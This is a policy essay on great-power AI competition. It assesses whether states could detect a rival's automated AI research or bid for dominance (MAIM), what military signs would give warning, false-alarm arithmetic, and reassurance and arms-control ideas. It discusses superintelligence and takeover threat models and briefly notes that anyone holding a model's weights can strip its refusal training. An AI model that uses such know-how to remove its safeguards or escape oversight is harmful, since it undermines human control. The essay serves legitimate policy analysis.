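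The value of the promise to embed evaluators will depend on what they can see and whom they can warn. An evaluator who sees only finished models could miss a project in which AI was doing most of the research. To catch that, evaluators would need to see research plans, records of computing use and models that the company does not intend to sell. They would also need permission to warn someone outside, such as a regulator. Even then, a foreign government might not believe them, since an American company would have let them in and could presumably ask them to leave. Embedded evaluators would therefore do more to protect the public from a company than to reassure China.

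### Could rivals see enough to deter one another?

The MAIM proposal depends heavily on what states can observe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance, at first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with missile strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage should deter everyone from seeking dominance. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival becomes dominant, so it must recognise the dangerous project in time to stop it.

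Hendrycks has suggested treating fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which he calls an "intelligence recursion", as a red line that would trigger sabotage if crossed. He thinks this would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt the research.

Arnold doubts that they could observe one another well enough. He thinks the proposal relies too much on chips and data centres, when a new algorithm might matter as much. Progress could also be too fast for spies to follow, and it may be spread among many laboratories. Spying could also make matters worse, because a spy monitoring a project can look just like one stealing from it.

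He describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival's AI work. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a breakthrough. Because missing a breakthrough could be fatal, a nervous government might prefer to risk a mistaken attack, and a rival that understood this would have a reason to strike first.

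MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that setting the red line at fully automated research would leave almost no margin for error. There may also be no clear moment when the line is crossed, because AI will take over research gradually and each step will look like a small extension of the last. Even the developers can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be, or how much they can improve it after training.

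MIRI also finds a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage lets states demand inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would prefer to draw the red lines much earlier, at chip factories and large data centres, which rivals can see.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say that in most forecasts a recursion would take months to years, long enough to respond. They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying what would count, and no rival has tested the threat. If a state did misjudge a red line, it would learn this from an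 early, limited act of sabotage.

Their first point is correct, since states would worry about hidden breakthroughs even if nobody had written about MAIM. This worry is a reason to look for better ways of observing AI projects, but it doesn't show that a threat of sabotage would work without them.

The comparison with cyberattacks is less persuasive. If an attacker blacked out half of America, everyone would know, and the only uncertainty would be how the government would react. A recursion might take place in a data centre without any visible change. A vague threat can deter an act that everyone will see, but is much less likely to deter one that the other side expects to get away with.

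The months-to-years estimate gives rivals time to act only if they recognize the recursion quickly. Suppose a rival needs six months to be confident that a recursion is under way and one month to sabotage it. If the recursion takes nine months, the rival has two months to spare, but if it takes three, the rival is four months late. The gradual start that MIRI describes would make it hard to recognize the recursion sooner. Sabotage might also only slow the project. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but development continued.

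However, Arnold seems to exaggerate how dispersed the leading work will be. The record for a single site has kept doubling, which suggests companies still find it worthwhile to put enormous numbers of chips in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres on this scale are too big and hot to put underground easily. A government that decided to act would therefore know where many of the most important computers were.

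Arnold notes that American AI companies have lax security and that the United States has more limits on domestic counterintelligence, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. China might therefore discover an American recursion from stolen messages well before the United States could discover a Chinese one. Chinese companies' habit of releasing models openly partly offsets this, but only for the models they choose to release.

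MIRI's alternative, a red line at the data centre, would be easier to monitor, but it comes rather late. Epoch already tracks 96 large AI data centres, and most of the companies that own them would object strongly to a rule that treated the buildings as a provocation. Enforcing such a rule now would mean closing or inspecting sites that run ordinary services for millions of people.

A state could escape the circular argument by basing its threat on something it can already see. It could demand inspections of every data centre above a certain size and threaten to attack if refused, without first knowing what was happening inside. But it would be threatening commercial property in peacetime on suspicion alone, and the other side could reasonably suspect that the inspectors had come to steal its models.

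## What a military build-up would show, and what warning would be worth

A government that can't see what a rival's AI is working on may still notice the resulting weapons, because the rival has to launch satellites, order drone motors and send submarines to sea. This evidence tends to come later than evidence of an AI lead, but it is a better guide to what the rival intends.

The table lists the evidence each route to dominance might leave for others to find. The entries are inferences from the programmes and cost estimates described earlier. "How early" is the time a rival might have between getting its first good clue and the capability being ready.

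| Route | Likely signs | Who could collect them | How early | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | Satellites that scan the sea with lasers, drones that follow submarines, then unusual fleet movements | Navies and space-tracking agencies | 1–3 years for the sensors, days to months for the movements | Ocean science, ordinary patrols, exercises |
| Missile defence | Interceptor tests, new launch sites, thousands of satellites | Almost anyone | 2–4 years | Protection against a small nuclear power |
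| Drones | Bulk orders for motors, batteries and explosives, then shipments towards the targets | Customs officers, suppliers and spies | Weeks to a year | Exports, or replacing stocks sent to an ally |
| Cyber | Intruders in power and military networks, a burst of repairs to the attacker's own | Network operators and security companies | Days to months, or not at all | Ordinary spying or crime, routine maintenance |
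| Biological | Odd purchases by laboratories, unexplained outbreaks, unusual vaccination campaigns | Health agencies, suppliers and defectors | Unreliable, since Biopreparat stayed hidden for 15 years | Vaccine research and pandemic planning |
| Economic | Very fast growth, rising spending on chips and power, robot factories | Anyone who reads official statistics | Years | An ordinary investment boom |

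Rivals would get the longest warning of the routes that need the most hardware, which are also the most likely to defeat nuclear retaliation. They might get no warning of a cyberattack, though a cyberattack alone would probably not bring lasting dominance. The biological route is more worrying because it needs little equipment and could kill on an enormous scale. But a disease would also threaten the attackers, who would have to protect their own population first, and vaccinating a whole country in secret would be hard.

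Other attackers have a similar problem. A state that planned to exploit a flaw in widely used software would want to repair its own computers first, and one that expected a few missiles to get through would want shelters. It therefore makes sense to watch how a rival protects itself as well as what it builds, but a country that only feared an attack would take the same precautions.

Several signs together are more informative than any one of them. Interceptors alone could be meant to stop North Korea's missiles, and laser satellites alone could be meant for mapping shallow seas. A state that bought both, and also began to follow its rival's submarines with drones, would find it harder to explain its actions. But different agencies usually collect this evidence, so someone has to put it together.

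### Things that stop appearing

Flerov's wartime guess about the American bomb shows that an absence can also be evidence. Observers looking for a military programme would watch specialists. A university group that studies submarine wakes might stop publishing and attending conferences, and nobody would advertise for replacements. A company might also never sell a product it had announced, or a ministry might stop releasing trade figures.

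Some gaps in publication would mean nothing. If a group publishes two papers a month on average, at random intervals, the chance that it publishes nothing for three months is about 0.25%, so a silence that long would be worth checking. But a government that watched 400 such groups would expect about one of them to go silent by chance in any three months. A group may also stop publishing because it lost its funding or because a company hired its members for commercial work.

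### Why the signs are ambiguous

Almost everything in the table has a peaceful or defensive use, and AI adds to the uncertainty. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, disagree about who was stronger, and go to war, each expecting to win. One of them might not know that an intruder was already inside its networks.

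Armed forces will also adopt AI for ordinary reasons. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) groups the likely changes into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Both a disarming strike and an ordinary war over Taiwan would depend heavily on finding hidden forces and breaking into networks.

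There may not be an obvious turning point either, just as MIRI warned there may not be one in the automation of AI research. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also expects AI to advance through many small steps and faster in some fields than in others. But he finds this reassuring, because no single step would then give anyone absolute power.

In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps says she thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI could be more dangerous than AGI itself. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because each side would know more clearly where the other stood. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, since hurried competitors neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and states that are racing have strong reasons to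 keep secrets.

### Military and civilian AI look alike

States have limited some dangerous weapons by treaty, but in another chapter of the collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that states could limit AI this way. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart. The same technology is also used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. Nuclear technology is easier to control on both counts, since it occupies a fairly narrow industry with plants that outsiders can observe.

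Inspections might be manageable if military AI either looked different from civilian AI or was kept apart from it. If it ran on its own recognisable machines, inspectors could count those and ignore the rest. If it looked the same but stayed in separate buildings, they could search those buildings without seeing any trade secrets. But if it looked the same and shared buildings with civilian AI, they would have to look closely at everything. Few governments would agree to that, because it would expose both their military plans and their companies' secrets.

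Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, rather than limit AI itself. It could do this through, for example, watermarks that others could check, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. It would not need every country to sign a treaty. Companies might join because governments would pay more for compliant systems and help with the costs, while companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. Rival governments might join because each wants to be able to tell what the other is building.

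The cartel would probably reduce honest confusion, but it would do less about a state determined to cheat, which could leave off the watermark. Changes to the software are especially easy to undo. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. Separate hardware would be harder to fake, but armed forces buy commercial chips because they are good and cheap. So the main benefit would be to clear innocent states of suspicion, leaving intelligence agencies fewer cases to investigate.

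### How often an alarm would be right

Fewer suspicious cases would help a great deal if real bids for dominance are rare. Imagine 1,000 situations in which a rival might be making one, and suppose it really is in 20 of them, or 2%. A monitoring agency raises the alarm in 90% of the real cases, and wrongly raises it in 5% of the others. It therefore gives 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, and the chance that any one alarm is right is

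18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Most of the agency's warnings would be false alarms even though it catches nine real cases out of ten, because there are 49 times as many harmless cases as real ones and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The risk also grows over time. An agency that assessed a harmless rival once a year would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, if its mistakes in different years were unrelated.

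A government might also have a second source, such as a spy inside the programme, that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes. Both sources would raise the alarm in about 16 of the 20 real cases and in only two or three of the harmless ones, so a double alarm would be right about 87% of the time. But a government that always waited for both would miss 19% of real cases, compared with 10% if it relied on one. If only the first source raised the alarm, the chance of a real bid would be about 4%, still twice the starting figure.

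Independent sources are hard to find. Two agencies that study the same satellite pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, and so will a spy and an eavesdropper who both rely on the same general, if he exaggerates. If the second source repeated half of the first one's false alarms, an alarm from both would be right only about 40% of the time. The best source to pair with satellite pictures is one with different weaknesses, such as an official who has seen the budget.

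The result also depends on how likely a real bid was in the first place.

| Chance of a real bid before any alarm | Chance that one alarm is right | Chance that two independent alarms are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 62% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A government that already distrusts its rival will think a single alarm is probably right, while a less suspicious one will think it is probably false, and both can be reasoning correctly from their prior beliefs. Reducing false alarms would make each alarm more reliable in either case. If Vaynman and Volpe's markings cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, a single alarm would be right about 65% of the time even from the 2% starting point.

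### Watching for weapons rather than for AGI

Better warning helps only if someone can act on it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, proposes a strategy that does not depend on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. It calls for making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, even if those change quickly. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Its priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

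*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique, describes the RAND paper in more detail. It says the paper finds it doubtful that states could reliably tell when a rival was close to AGI, and criticises MAIM for assuming that they could. The critique says the paper also proposes a National Intelligence Center for AI to look for destabilising applications of AI, and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up work on countermeasures. This account is second-hand, but it fits the emphasis on countermeasures in RAND's own summary.

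Even if governments never agree on whether a system counts as AGI, they have good reason to expect early warning of weapons that need hardware, such as a fleet of drones that hunts submarines, because these are physical objects that can be observed. The critic argues that if nobody can detect the arrival of AGI, nobody should expect to detect its dangerous applications early enough. This objection is stronger for cyberattacks, where the dangerous application may be an ordinary model with different instructions.

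A government that watches for applications also gets its warning later. Suppose a network for finding submarines takes three years to build, the middle of Pimpale's range, and the defender recognises it after 18 months, when the first satellites go up. The remaining 18 months might be enough to make decoys and change patrol routes, but not to build a new type of submarine. The defender would do much better if it had already designed its countermeasures and only had to produce them. This is a strong reason to set up a response agency before a threat appears.

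The *Analytical Evaluation Report* also objects that the strategy may cost more than RAND suggests, because equipment must be dispersed and duplicated, and that doing this may slow research. New agencies can also slow decisions. Its most serious objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that countermeasures always came too late, in which case riding out the transition would only postpone defeat. No warning system could solve that problem unless the defender had comparable AI of its own.

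Mazarr also puts resilience first. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines it with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and promises not to attack the other side's AI. Resilience here means better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and a population that knows how to cope with disruption. He would also harden the AI industry, disperse it and hide parts of it. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Mueller also lists concealment among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed.

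Concealment conflicts with the rest of the strategy, though. A hidden data centre is harder to attack, but a rival would also expect an opponent making a secret bid for dominance to hide its data centres. Concealment would make false alarms more likely and real ones harder to confirm. Hardened buildings and spare equipment would protect the industry and arouse less suspicion.

### Sabotage

A state that received a warning could also try to stop the programme. Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat to do this is credible. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and that any country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. The first objection is weaker if the sabotage is only meant to delay the leader, since a cyberattack on a few of the largest sites might be enough.

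Even an unreliable threat might tempt both sides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the two countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In the model, the two countries sabotage each other, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

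Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging, because in many games players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. The outlook improves when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. The results depend on the payoffs he chose, so they help explain why sabotage might be tempting but not how likely it is.

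### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to monitor American AI development closely. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could let China see that would make it less afraid. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if American AI made it easy to do so. The purpose of this restraint would be to avoid a preventive war that could be terrible for Americans too, rather than to do rivals a favour.

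A simple promise would not be very convincing, and many expensive gestures would be no better. If a leader with good intentions spent a fortune to prove them, a leader that secretly planned to dominate everyone would be willing to spend the same, because it would gain even more from avoiding an early attack. Rivals therefore could not tell from the spending which kind of leader they faced. A promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt the leader much more than keeping it.

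The United States could arrange this, for example, by keeping a large stock of American AI chips in a country it does not control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. To deter an aggressive leading state, however, the stock would have to be large enough that the state valued it more than dominance, and a state strong enough to dominate others might be able to take the chips back by force.

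Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and automatic systems that would shut down American military data centres if the United States struck first. Both ideas are speculative. Either side might try to deceive the sensors, and rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no other weapons without these limits.

More modest steps are possible sooner. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave, give Congress more say over a first strike, or tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes. But new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming. Leaders also change, and their aims may change as their power grows, so a rival may doubt that today's restraint will last.

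Fortunately, restraint has to reduce fear only far enough. In a simplified version of their model, a rival that expects to be dominated with probability *p* holds back from war as long as

p ≤ c / V,

where *c* is the cost of the war and *V* is the loss from being dominated. Suppose the loss would be ten times the cost of the war. The rival then holds back if *p* is no more than 10%.

The rival may be unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is on course to achieve it, and whether the United States would use it. If it gives each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, then *p*, the chance that all three are true, is 12.5% and the rival has a reason to attack. If American restraint lowers the last chance to 25%, *p* falls to about 6% and the rival holds back, even though it still has serious doubts about American intentions. The numbers are illustrative,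 but they show why imperfect reassurance might be worth having.

### Agreements and the US–China dialogue

An agreement could bind both sides at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting the development of more dangerous AI while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. A clear ban would make some evidence easier to interpret, because a secret training run would be a violation whatever its purpose. Someone would still have to find the run, but nobody would have to prove that it was part of a bid for dominance.

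The United States and China have agreed to much less than that. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

Such talks could still be useful when an alarm has a 27% chance of being right. Before acting, a worried government could ask what the new satellites were for and compare the answer with its other evidence. A state with something to hide would lie, so the answer alone would prove little. Patell and Guest point out that regular contact also helps a government find out whether its reassurances are working. Without it, the government might not learn that they had failed until its rival attacked.

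### The same warning can lead to defence or attack

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran six times, in which the participants advised an American president. The participants first heard from the intelligence agencies that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for the government's support.

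Participants in the exercise drew opposite conclusions from the same reports, which shows that a warning doesn't determine the response. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. The exercise can't show what a real president would do.

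Patell and Guest's condition gives a rough idea of when a warning might lead to war. If an alarm has a 27% chance of being right, a preventive attack makes sense only if being dominated would be at least 3.7 times as bad as the war. After a second, independent alarm, that threshold falls to about 1.15 times. Both figures assume that the attack would certainly work. If it had an even chance of working, they would double to about 7.4 and 2.3.

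A war between nuclear powers would usually be too destructive for this rule to favour an attack, but the rule could easily favour the sabotage that worried Mueller more. If leaders thought sabotaging a data centre would be only a hundredth as bad for them as being dominated, the rule would favour it whenever the chance of a real bid was above 1%. Even the alarm that a second source had failed to confirm would be enough, because it had a 4% chance of being right.

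Cheap defensive measures also make sense when an alarm is unlikely to be true, and they do less harm if it turns out to be false. In *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, Chessen (2026) reviews seven broad strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns that committing to one too early or too late would close off other options. A government that responds to a doubtful alarm by repairing its networks or moving its missile launchers around can still choose any of the seven strategies later.

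Some defensive measures look like preparations for an attack. A country that fears a disarming strike will probably send more submarines to sea, but unusual submarine movements are also one of the signs that such a strike is coming. Its rival may then put its own forces on alert, which could start the kind of crisis that worried Fearon more than a planned attack. Repaired software and spare power supplies are much less likely to alarm anyone, but they take time to put in place, so a government would have to pay for them before it had any warning.
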